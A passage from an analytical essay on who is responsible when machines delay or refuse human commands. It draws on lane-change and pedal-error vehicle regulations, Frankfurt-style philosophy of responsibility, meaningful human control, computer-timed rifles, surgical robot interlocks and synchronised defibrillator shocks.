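A 02 series allows more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes the January 2026 debate, in which Norway's representative worried that the systems were coming too close to automated driving and China's asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the task force replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety defects, which did not really answer China's question. The countries' committee adopted the 02 series in June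 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the series cannot bind anyone before late December 2026.

The introduction to Regulation 171 compares manoeuvres started by the driver with those started by the car and concludes that "in either case, the responsibility remains with the driver." The 01 series keeps this sentence but drops a statement elsewhere that only the driver is in charge of controlling the vehicle. The sentence carries less legal weight than it appears to, because Regulation 171 sets conditions for approving vehicles and its introduction states that it is not intended to set requirements for drivers. National law and the courts determine who pays after a crash.

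### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

Lane-change systems are designed on the assumption that the driver meant her command. Pedal-error control is designed for cases where she presses the wrong pedal by mistake. A driver who presses the accelerator when she means to brake has given a clear command, but it is the opposite of what she intends, so a car that refuses it is doing what she wants.

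Regulation 175, on "acceleration control for pedal error", entered into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations lists 59 parties to it. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* explains that the car uses sensors to detect objects in front of and behind it, and prevents sudden unwanted acceleration. Unlike in the lane change, the car refuses the driver's command without first holding it. The regulation covers only passenger vehicles with automatic transmission, because British crash data showed that seven out of eight pedal errors happened in automatics. Japan proposed it after finding that older drivers there were eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal.

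An override is hard to design for this gate. Under Regulation 171, a driver who wants more acceleration than the system is giving her presses the accelerator harder. But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will also press harder, and the more frightened she is, the harder she will press. A safe override would therefore have to be something that nobody does in a panic, such as lifting the foot off and pressing again, or using a separate switch. A driver trapped on a level crossing, for example, might need the override to escape by accelerating into the lowered barrier in front of her.

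GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) summarises an early meeting at which Germany's expert said that such systems needed regulation because they could override the driver. OICA's expert pointed out that regulators had not yet accepted overrides even for automatic emergency braking. France's expert asked what was known about false positives, but neither that summary nor the UN's later announcement contains a false-positive rate.

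The rate of wrongful refusals is especially important because pedal errors are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 hard presses near an obstacle is a mistake, and that the car wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the intended ones. It would then wrongly refuse about ten drivers for every mistake it caught. That might still be worthwhile, since most wrongful refusals would only briefly annoy the driver, while a single pedal error can kill someone. It would be less worthwhile if many of the wrongful refusals happened while drivers were pulling out in front of traffic.

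Work on a global version of the rule was under way in 2026. In 2022 the American expert had asked why the rule should come under the 1958 agreement, which the United States has not joined. A global regulation would avoid that problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists the working papers, including research tests by Transport Canada, an analysis of Korean cases, a plan for a driving-simulator experiment and a list of research questions. Much of this is basic research, although the rule is already in force in 59 places.

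### A motorcycle at second two

A driver is doing 100 km/h on a motorway, in the right-hand lane of three, behind a slower lorry. Her car has a rear sensor range of 55 metres, the shortest that Regulation 79 allows, which testers check with a motorcycle. With that range, the car may ordinarily change lanes only above about 85 km/h. She checks the middle lane, finds it empty and signals. Then a motorcycle doing 130 km/h moves from the left-hand lane into the middle one.

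| Seconds after the signal | What happens | Distance of the motorcycle behind the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver pushes the indicator | Not yet in the middle lane |
| 1.0 | The car may start to move sideways | Not yet in the middle lane |
| 1.5 | The car starts to drift towards the line | Not yet in the middle lane |
| 2.0 | The motorcycle enters the middle lane | 60 m |
| 2.6 | The motorcycle comes within sensor range | 55 m |
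| 3.0 | The front tyre touches the line | 52 m |

Whether the car may cross at 3.0 seconds depends on a minimum distance, which Regulation 79 calculates from the speed of the car, v_c, and of the vehicle behind, v_m:

S = (v_m − v_c) × 0.4 s + (v_m − v_c)² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v_c × 1 s

The first term is the distance the motorcycle gains on the car before its rider starts to brake, and the second is what it gains while he brakes at 3 m/s². The third is a one-second gap between the two vehicles. Here the terms are 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, about 43 metres in all. The motorcycle is 52 metres away, so the car crosses, and the rider has to brake at about 1.7 m/s², which is fairly gentle.

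If the software starts the drift 1.2 seconds later, the tyre would reach the line at 4.2 seconds. By then the motorcycle is 42 metres away and the car has to refuse. The driver has done the same thing in both versions, and both times fall within the permitted window. The rider has to brake only in the first version, and the sole reason is the difference in when the car began to move. A seven-second limit would not have let the car carry out the request either, because the motorcycle does not pass until after second nine.

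### Is it fair to leave responsibility with the driver?

Experiments on blame in shared-control cars, and court cases about driver assistance, show whom people blame, but not whether the driver deserves it.

Regulators argue that the driver remains responsible because the system assists her without replacing her. She must watch the road throughout, and she can override the system whenever she likes by cancelling its action or steering against it. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to allow for her reaction time, so that she can intervene safely at any point in a manoeuvre.

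This case is quite strong for the motorcycle in the example. Even if the rider never braked, he would take more than seven seconds to reach the car after entering the lane. A driver who looked in her mirror at any point in the first few seconds could have steered back.

It is hard for the driver to know when to look. A driver who changes lanes by hand knows when she is going to move, so she can take her last look just before. When the car times the move, she knows only that it will reach the line at some point within two seconds, and she cannot watch the mirror all that time with a lorry in front of her. She gets some warning when the car begins to drift. Regulation 79 limits the sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² beyond that of the bend, so a tyre 0.9 metres from the line needs at least 1.3 seconds to get there. In that time she would have to feel the drift, check the mirror, judge the motorcycle's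 speed and cancel. The 01 series of Regulation 171 ordinarily forbids manufacturers to assume that a driver with her hands off the wheel can respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel in less than one second. A driver already holding the wheel will respond faster, but 1.3 seconds is still very little time for all four steps.

The gap test is harder on the rider, who gets 0.4 seconds to start braking. That may be reasonable for someone who has watched an indicator flash for three seconds, but this rider had been in the lane for only one second. Regulation 171 is more generous, raising the allowance to 1.4 seconds if the car has not had the approaching vehicle fully in view for at least a second. In the example, this increases the required distance to 51 metres. The motorcycle was 52 metres away, so the gap would only just have passed the test.

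Drivers also supervise less reliably than the regulators' argument requires. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. It adds that the car can monitor a driver's hands and eyes but cannot directly detect whether the driver is paying attention. A letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) describes a further risk, that drivers will start lane changes without checking ahead and to the side because they expect the system to have done so, while the system relies on the driver to have checked. The crane accident happened in much the same way.

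In *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* (2024), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that drivers would be held responsible for manoeuvres they had not made themselves, referring to lane changes that the car starts without the driver's consent. The objection is weaker when the driver commands the lane change, but it still applies to the timing, which the car controls.

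It seems fair to hold the driver responsible for deciding to change lanes, for looking before she signals, and for any danger she had several seconds to notice. If a danger appears in the last second or so before the system releases her command, much of the responsibility should go to the manufacturer, which chose the sensor range and the moment when the car starts to drift. A motorcycle that cuts in after the car has crossed the line is a different case, because it would also have surprised a driver steering by hand, so the system's control of the timing made little difference.

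The gaze condition in the 01 series would help with the period between the driver's consent and the car's movement, because it ties her last look to when the car moves rather than to when she consented. But it applies only to manoeuvres that the car proposes or starts, so it doesn't cover a driver who commands the lane change herself, even though her last look may be just as old.

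## Whether a person controls an action without choosing its moment

Most people think it unfair to blame someone for something she could not have avoided. The principle of alternate possibilities states this idea more exactly: a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) named the principle and argued that it is false. The dispute matters for gating because a crane operator without a cancel button can do nothing about the bricks once she has pressed the button to move them, and a driver whose car times the lane change may have only a second or so to stop it.

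### An intervener who stays idle

In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and waits to see what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt explains that removing Black from the story would not change what happened or why, and adds in a footnote that a suitably programmed machine could replace him. Frankfurt's revised, narrower principle is that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

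Like Black, a gate may not intervene at all. Suppose the operator presses "lower" while the load is hanging still. The controller starts the winch at once, though it would have held the command if the load had been swinging. She deserves the same credit or blame as she would on a crane without a gate. If she lowers the bricks onto a colleague's belongings, she isn't excused by the fact that the crane would have stopped her from lowering a swinging load.

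The operator could also have left the button alone, because a gate can only delay or block what she has decided and cannot make her press. Jones has no such choice, since Black makes sure that he decides as Black wants. Defenders of the original principle can therefore point to a plain alternative in the operator's case, but have had to look hard for one in Jones's. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one attempt, the "flicker of freedom" reply. On this reply, Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign.

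*Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* (Hunt and Shabo, 2013) describes a harder problem with the sign. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, people who think that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones was responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise. A gate avoids this problem because it waits for the command and then tests the load, without predicting anything.

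The gate stops resembling Black when it intervenes, as real gates often do. In the accident, the worker walked underneath during the eight-second hold. The gate does not explain why the operator pressed, but it helps explain why anyone got hurt. She pressed because she wanted the bricks down, so Frankfurt's revised principle does not excuse her for lowering them. The principle gives less guidance about the timing, because Black either takes over Jones's decision or leaves it alone, and never just postpones the result.

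### How much the exact moment matters

Timing did come up in later versions of the example. In one by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, a man called Joe decides to evade taxes. To decide against it, he would first have had to pay more attention to his moral reasons, and a neuroscientist's device would have taken over his mind as soon as he paid that attention. The critics Palmer and Franklin pointed out that the takeover would take time. Joe could therefore have avoided deciding at exactly the moment he did, and in their view he is responsible only for deciding at that moment.

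Hunt and Shabo reply that the exact moment usually matters very little. In their example, a gunman named Zeke stares into his victim's eyes for either one second or two before deciding to shoot. He is to blame for the same thing to the same degree in both cases. The exact moment is about as relevant as whether he stands behind the desk or beside the filing cabinet.

They accept that there are exceptions. In one, Martians have put a chip in Patsy's brain that will make her decide to set off a bomb at the climax of a big public event. She could put on a helmet that would delay the signal for several minutes, until the crowd has gone. If she leaves the helmet off, she isn't responsible for deciding to set off the bomb, but she may be responsible for deciding to do it while the crowd is there.

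The crane operator's case is the reverse of Patsy's. The operator chose whether the bricks came down but not when, and the timing determined whether anyone was underneath. Hunt and Shabo's argument is a good reason to hold her responsible for lowering the bricks. It does not make her responsible for the eight seconds, because this is one of the unusual cases in which the moment is not a trivial detail.

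### Guidance control

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that responsibility requires "guidance control" rather than the freedom to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among those who see no connection between responsibility and that freedom. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises guidance control as two conditions on the mechanism that produces an action. That mechanism is normally the person's own deliberation.

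The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. A person using it must be able to recognise a strong reason to act or not to act, and follow it, in a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to help someone in the street but cannot make himself leave the house does not meet this condition. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which means she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and she has evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashed people do not meet this second condition, even if they respond to reasons.

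The operator had guidance control over her press, because she would not have pressed if she had seen a worker under the load. Whether she also had guidance control over the lowering depends on what the mechanism includes. If it includes only her own thinking, it could not respond to anything after t0. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose to include the machines through which people act, following philosophers who hold that the mind can extend into tools. On that view, the mechanism that lowered the bricks was the operator and the controller together. It would have responded to a swinging load at any time up to t1, but to a worker only if the operator was watching and had a cancel button.

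Whether the operator meets the ownership condition depends on what she knew, as did her acceptance of the release condition. If she knew about the fifteen-second expiry, she cannot blame the controller's timing, just as someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. But she could fairly complain if the site engineer had lengthened the expiry overnight without telling her.

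A secret change of this kind resembles a manipulation case, in which someone typically acts for reasons that seem to be her own but that somebody else has planted in her. Such cases are a problem for both Frankfurt's and Fischer's views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*. The crane case is easier to judge because the site engineer has changed what happens to the operator's command, not her reasons.

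### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats had been demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn guidance control into two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to a whole system of people and machines.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Applied to a worker under the load, the test has two parts:

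- If someone were underneath, the crane would not lower the bricks.
- If nobody were underneath and nothing else were wrong, it would.

The crane passes the second part of the test and fails the first. It might lower thousands of loads without hurting anyone and still fail, because the test concerns what it would do if somebody walked underneath. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was only detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. The crane similarly uses a steady load as a proxy for a safe one. It could pass without a better sensor. They suggest that a car that cannot handle pedestrians could still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps pedestrians out, and a fence around the landing area would do the same for the crane.

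Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The paper describes a case in which no single person meets both conditions, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen at the building site. The manufacturer's engineers might know that the controller never checks the ground, while the operator expects to answer for accidents but thinks the winch starts at once.

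A person can also be responsible because of what they did earlier, as a drunk driver is because he was sober when he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do. Similarly, the crane operator should look for a cancel button before her shift. Designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

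### Good reasons that belong to someone else

Under the tracking condition, the reasons the system follows must be human, but they need not be the operator's. Suppose the site engineer adds a rule that the crane must wait whenever a lorry is reversing behind the site office, because the lorry driver cannot see the load. The operator cannot see the lorry either. She presses "lower" because three bricklayers are standing idle, but the crane waits, responding to a better reason than hers.

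On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this crane can be under meaningful human control, but the site engineer controls the timing. If the wait caused harm, for instance because a worn strap gave way while the bricks were hanging, it would be a mistake to hold the operator responsible for the delay just because a human was in control. Meeting the account's conditions can show that the system is under some human control, but it does not show that the person who gave the command controls what happens to it afterward.

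In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures beforehand keep enough control without such a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an effect that is distant in time and space, but they doubt that present procedures give commanders a good enough understanding of the weapons. If they are right, a delay of eight seconds, or even eight months, does not by itself end a person's control. But a longer delay leaves more time for the relevant facts to change, so the gate must be able to respond to more of them.

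### Rifles that time the shot

With some computer-assisted rifles, pulling the trigger only permits a shot, and the computer fires when it detects that the aim is right. The shooter chooses the target and whether to shoot, while the computer controls the timing. The computer also has some influence over whether the gun fires at all, because the aim may never be right.

There is a good argument that the shooter keeps full control. A human chooses the target and permits the shot, and the computer has no purpose of its own and only applies a test that helps the bullet go where the shooter wanted. Shooters also often don't choose the moment when they fire without a computer. Hunt and Shabo describe a sniper who has one window in view and can fire only when his victim walks past it. The victim's movements fix the time of the shot, and nobody would think the sniper less responsible for that.

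But the moment can determine who is hit. Suppose a hunter permits a shot at a deer, and a walker steps out of the trees beside it before the gun is correctly aimed. The hunter has already made his decision, and if the computer tests only the aim, it will not wait for the walker to move. Hunt and Shabo's sniper did not choose the moment either, but he decided to fire after he saw his victim at the window, so he could have held back if a child had appeared there instead.

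If the aim is already right when the hunter pulls the trigger, the computer does not intervene, just as Black does not, and the hunter is as responsible as with any other rifle. If the computer has to wait, his guidance control depends on whether he can still withdraw permission. Suppose the gun fires only while he keeps the trigger pulled. He can then cancel the shot by letting go, and because his finger is already on the trigger, he is much better placed than the crane operator was. This helps little, though, if the wait is shorter than the time he needs to notice the walker and let go. The rifle by itself fails to track the walker, and the hunter can make up for that only when the wait is long enough. Tracing is easier to satisfy if he has trained with the rifle and knows that it may not fire at once.

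Miller (2025) treats control over autonomous weapons as a matter of degree, and thinks that how much is enough depends on factors such as the weapon's force and range and how close civilians are. This seems right for the rifle as well. Leaving the moment to the computer matters very little on a closed shooting range but could matter a great deal beside a public footpath. Even there, an unsteady shooter with an ordinary rifle may be more likely to miss the deer and hit a walker, so the computer can give the shooter more control over where the bullet goes while taking away control over when it leaves.

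Responsibility can then be divided much as it was for the lane change. The hunter is also responsible for choosing a place where people might walk. If the walker appeared too late for the hunter to let go but early enough for the computer to have withheld the shot, whoever decided what the computer should check shares the responsibility.

### Supervising a machine that can refuse

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks philosophers worry too much about responsibility gaps because they imagine that machines act on their own. A self-driving car has a kind of agency, since it pursues goals and follows rules. But people set the goals, supervise the car and can stop or change it, so the car and the people are collaborating. Nyholm compares this to a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision. In another example, an adult and a child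 rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started and directs the robbery, so the adult is responsible.

Nyholm's model suits gating in one respect, because the human starts the action. Nyholm lists questions for finding out which human is most responsible. They are about cars and military robots, but they apply easily to the crane.

| Question | Answer for the crane |
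|---|---|
| Who supervises it while it operates? | The operator, if she keeps watching |
| Who can start it or stop it? | The operator can start it, but needs a cancel button to stop it |
| Whose preferences does its timing follow? | The manufacturer's and the site engineer's |
| Who can best observe what it does? | The operator |
| Who understands roughly how it works? | The manufacturer, and the operator if someone has trained her |

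The answers point to different people, and Nyholm recognises this difficulty. When an owner chooses a car's destination and the company determines how the car gets there, Nyholm leaves open which of them is more responsible. Nyholm also thinks ownership and official roles matter, so the contractor that runs the site would have to be considered too.

Gating is a further problem for Nyholm's model, in which humans have authority over the machine as a parent has over a child. A gate controls when the operator's command takes effect, and the operator has to accept its timing. The people who wrote the release condition are the ones in the parent's role, and they may be hundreds of miles away when the bricks come down.

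Nyholm also takes supervision for granted. In an example based on a Tesla with its autopilot on, the human is responsible because she is supervising the car and would take over if necessary. The limits on attention and reaction time that weaken the regulators' case for lane changes apply here too. Nyholm limits the account to machines that people can stop or at least update. If a crane has no cancel button, the manufacturer could still update it after the accident. That would be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible for the next injury, but it would not have given the operator control over this one.

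### Care and attention

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, objects to the focus on control because asking whether the human or the algorithm "pulls the lever" leaves out the people the action affects. Parks starts from the feminist ethics of care, which sees morality as noticing and responding to other people's needs. For Parks, humans and machines have genuine shared autonomy only when the machine's abilities are combined with human attentiveness and someone can explain, apologise and put things right.

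Parks's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. American crash investigators found that the software had detected her six seconds before impact but classified her as several different things in turn. By design, the car left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was not paying adequate attention, and nobody noticed that a person was in danger.

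The crane accident fits this description closely. Parks also draws attention to the worker, who appears in the tracking condition only as a fact the crane should respond to. Parks asks, in a question taken from the political theorist Joan Tronto, whether the people affected can signal their distress to the system. A stop button at ground level would have let the worker do that, but none of the questions about the operator's control would have led anyone to suggest one.

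However, Parks's requirement that a human be attentive seems too strong for short waits. A sensor that stopped the winch whenever somebody was underneath would have protected the worker better than an attentive operator with no cancel button. Parks could reply that such a sensor extends human care, as a car's blind-spot warning does. But then no human has to be attentive at the moment of release, as long as somebody was attentive when designing the gate.

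Being able to apologise does not settle how much anyone is to blame. The operator, the site engineer and the manufacturer could all explain themselves to the worker and still disagree about their shares of the blame. One of Parks's remedies is to ask passengers early on whether the car should protect its occupants or minimise harm overall, but passengers would again be giving an instruction before they know the facts.

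### Felt control and actual control in a driving simulator

An experiment at Delft University of Technology shows how much people's sense of control can differ from their actual control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept a constant 50 km/h on a two-way country road, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles while facing oncoming traffic.

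Each driver did one trial without automation and eight with it, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In traded control, the automation gave up control completely when the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again after the driver eased off for more than a second. Neither mode was a gate, because the car never stored a command for later. But in every automated trial the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

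After each trial, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The statements covered three of the four properties that earlier work had derived from tracking and tracing: whether the driver and the car understood each other, whether the driver could control the outcome, and whether the driver felt responsible. The researchers left out the remaining property, a clear definition of the situations in which the system may operate, because it was the same in both modes.

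Drivers performed better on several measures in shared control than in traded control. In traded control, they reacted to the swerve 1.33 standard deviations later, their hardest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations stronger, and they came closer to a collision, with a minimum time to collision 0.35 standard deviations shorter. Exploratory comparisons suggested that drivers also felt more in control in shared control.

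The ratings matched behaviour much less well. George and colleagues had predicted fifteen links between the two, but the data supported only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Any feeling of being understood was an illusion, because the automation followed a fixed path.

Another link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the swerve reported more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Complacency doesn't explain this well, because shared control had both faster reactions and higher ratings. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge; if so, a driver could feel most in control just after nearly hitting someone.

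The study is small, drew its participants from one university community, and is presented as a trial of the method. It also states that drivers who feel in control may not be, so the ratings do not measure tracking and tracing directly. The question about responsibility covered only whether drivers were aware of their own responsibility, not whether an outcome could properly be traced to them.

Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues had told them beforehand that the automation might fail and that they would have to intervene, and think this was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system limited what they could do. A crane operator who has been told every morning that she is responsible for the load may well feel responsible for the worker's injury, even if she had no way to stop the winch.

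## Surgical robots and medical devices that wait or refuse

Wrongly refusing a command is a much more serious error in medicine than on a building site. A load of bricks left hanging rarely hurts anyone, but a patient whose heart has stopped pumping can die while a device holds a command. Some medical devices check the position of a tool or the surgeon's gaze before carrying out a command, and others check the patient's heartbeat or breathing.

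### Boundaries around the bone

A surgeon controls a surgical robot through a stream of small hand commands. A virtual fixture is a software boundary that stops or resists her tool at the edge of a permitted region. In knee replacements with Stryker's Mako robot, for example, the surgeon guides a saw mounted on a robotic arm, and the arm keeps the blade inside the region the team planned beforehand. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* describes an earlier system, Acrobot (short for "active-constraint robot"), as a prototype of these designs.

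The release condition here depends on the blade's position rather than on time. The software keeps checking that position and does not store a push that fails the check, so a rejected push in effect expires immediately.

Other fixtures only resist the tool when it crosses a boundary. In the simplest kind, the boundary acts like a spring, and the force on the surgeon's hand is F = k × d, where k is the stiffness and d is how far the tool has gone past the boundary. If k is 5 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes with 10 newtons gets 2 mm past it. She can override the fixture by pushing harder, and the designer's choice of k determines how much harder she has to push.

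The knee robots follow their plans closely. *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach using the Mako® 2.0* reports cuts within 0.5 mm of the target thickness. In *High-precision universality*, a test of a different robot on model bones, mean errors ranged from 0.34 to 0.57 mm, and all 40 cases stayed within 1 mm. But robots are not always more accurate than skilled surgeons. *Accuracy of the Imageless Mode of the ROSA Robotic System* cites a study of 36 Mako operations with average errors of 0.4 to 0.7 mm, and another of 203 operations in which experienced surgeons using manual instruments and callipers had average errors of 0.1 mm or less on the thigh bone. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the surgeons' errors also varied less.

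These figures measure how closely the saw follows the plan, so they would be just as good if the plan were wrong. They also leave out anything the boundary doesn't cover. In the Mako technique, the arm guides the cut, so the surgeon needs to see less of the knee, but the team still places metal retractors to protect the ligaments, and the senior surgeon still measures each piece of bone with callipers.

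Soft tissue is harder because it moves and changes shape. *Touching the tumor boundary* (2025) is a pilot study of ultrasound-based fixtures for removing breast tumours. In *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026), people took about as long to cut artificial tissue with a fixture (43.9 seconds on average) as without one (43.2 seconds). Half the users found the forces too high and wanted more freedom, while the other half thought them close to ideal.

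Surgery on a beating heart poses a timing problem because the heart's surface can move by a centimetre or more with each beat. Researchers have built experimental robots that predict this motion and move the instruments with it, so that the surgeon can work almost as if the heart were still. These robots add movement to the surgeon's commands but do not delay them. A robot that controlled the timing would delay each stitch until the short rest between beats. Neither approach is in routine clinical use.

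### Controls that stop working when the surgeon looks away

On the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console with her head in a viewer and moves two hand controllers. If she takes her head out of the viewer, the robot's arms lock in place, according to *Problem Solver*, an article by the manufacturer, Intuitive. A sensor detects whether her head is in the viewer, as described in the documentation for dVRK, a research kit built from da Vinci parts.

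Medtronic's Hugo has an open screen, so it needs another way to detect whether the surgeon is watching. *Cholecystectomy with the Hugo™ robotic-assisted surgery system* describes sensors that track the surgeon's 3D glasses and can stop the instruments from following her hands if she looks away. American regulators cleared Hugo for urology in December 2025, according to Today's Medical Developments' *Medtronic's Hugo robotic-assisted surgery system makes US debut*. A patent, *Interlock mechanisms to disengage and engage a teleoperation mode*, lists other possible sensors, including one for pressure on the surgeon's chair.

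Unlike the crane's controller, these interlocks check the person who gives the command. They are meant to ensure that the surgeon is looking when the instruments move, much as the newer UN rule does for drivers when a car proposes a lane change. But detecting her head in the viewer shows only that she could be watching, and her instruments may be outside the camera's view. MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic has added a visual notification for that case, which leaves the decision to stop with the surgeon.

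An interlock's wrongful refusal is usually brief, since the surgeon can look back at the screen and carry on. The delay could matter more if a vessel began to tear just as she turned to answer the anaesthetist, and she needed a second to get her instruments back.

### Synchronised cardioversion, step by step

Cardioversion is an electric shock that returns a fast or irregular heartbeat to normal. On a heart trace, each beat has a group of waves with a sharp spike, the QRS complex, when the main pumping chambers activate, and a lower bump, the T wave, as they recover. A shock during the T wave can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the chambers quiver and pump no blood. The American Heart Association's *Part 9* (2025), a guideline on advanced life support, therefore recommends timing the shock to the QRS complex when the beats have a uniform shape.

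Stryker's *LIFEPAK 20 Defibrillator/Monitor Operating Instructions* set out the procedure for one hospital device:

1. The clinician presses SYNC. A light blinks with each QRS complex the device detects, and a triangle marks each one on the screen.
2. She checks the triangles. If they sit on the T wave, she selects another lead, meaning a different electrical view of the heart.
3. She sets the energy, charges the device and makes sure that nobody is touching the patient or the bed.
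4. She confirms the rhythm, then presses the SHOCK button and keeps holding it. This is the initiation, t0.
5. The device fires at the next QRS complex it detects, t1, and a message confirms that it has delivered the energy.

In the notation used for the crane:

t1 = min { t ≥ t0 : the device detects an R wave at t }, provided she holds the button from t0 to t1.

At 150 heartbeats a minute, the R waves are 0.4 seconds apart, so that is the longest she should have to wait. She can cancel by letting go, but hardly anyone could notice a problem and react that quickly, so her protection is mainly the check in step 2.

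The LIFEPAK also puts a time limit on the stored charge, though not on her press. It disarms if nobody presses the button within 60 seconds. A comparable ZOLL device disarms if it has not fired within 60 seconds of charging, and its tone changes to intermittent beeps for the last ten seconds.

### Shocks at the wrong moment

In *Shockingly Unreliable*, Buckley, McClintic and colleagues (2026) describe a 65-year-old woman whose heart was beating about 150 times a minute. Her blood pressure was falling, so the emergency team sedated her and set the defibrillator to sync mode. The defibrillator counted every QRS complex twice and delivered the shock on the second marker, when the heart was vulnerable. She went into ventricular fibrillation, and it took 26 minutes to restore her circulation. She recovered and went home.

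The printed strip clearly shows the double markers. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the patient's obesity weakened the signal, and they advise clinicians to check the markers by eye before every shock. That is sensible, but a device that counts each beat twice also measures a heart rate of about 300 instead of 150, and its designers could perhaps have made it warn about such a jump.

*Ventricular Fibrillation Following Electrical Cardioversion* (Seidl, Haug and Nee, 2026) describes a German case that combined this error with an outdated decision. A patient in their 60s had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and three shocks failed to correct it. The patient's normal rhythm returned before the fourth shock, so there was no longer any reason to give it. The defibrillator misidentified a T wave as an R wave, and the shock caused ventricular fibrillation.

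The wait after the press was presumably less than a second, so the rhythm had almost certainly changed before the press. Holding the button showed that the clinician still wanted to give the shock, but not that anyone had checked the rhythm again. The device timed the shock but left the staff to decide whether to give it. Seidl and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the current rhythm and the synchronisation.

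Defibrillators can also release a shock wrongly for other reasons. A ZOLL manual chapter, *Manual Defibrillation*, advises against using hand-held paddles to detect the heartbeat in sync mode, because moving them can produce a signal that resembles an R wave. RecallCheck, a site that copies American recall records, lists 66,150 Philips HeartStart MRx units as recalled because they might deliver an unsynchronised shock.

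### When there is no R wave

In ventricular fibrillation the trace is chaotic, with no QRS complexes. The patient needs a shock at once, and it no longer has to be timed to the heartbeat. Woods and Ehrat, in *Cardioversion and Defibrillation*, explain to students that a device in sync mode would hold the energy while it waited for an R wave that never appears. The patient would get no treatment, even though the clinician had given the right command and the device was working as designed.

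Trying to shock ventricular fibrillation with a defibrillator in sync mode has been a common user error, according to Edelson and Abella's *Resuscitation Errors* (2007). They also report the findings of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) working group that reviewed defibrillator problems in the late 1980s, including 1,327 failure reports. The group concluded that user errors caused most of the failures. Edelson and Abella give no separate count for sync-mode errors, and defibrillators have changed since the review.

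Stryker's troubleshooting table offers two remedies when a device in sync mode detects no QRS complexes: change the lead, or turn sync mode off, which on the LIFEPAK takes one more press of SYNC. Changing the lead helps if the heart has regular beats that the device cannot pick up. In ventricular fibrillation it only uses up time, so the clinician has to work out which case she is facing before she can choose.

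A related rhythm, polymorphic ventricular tachycardia, has QRS complexes that change shape from beat to beat. The American Heart Association warns that devices cannot synchronise to it reliably and recommends an immediate unsynchronised shock.

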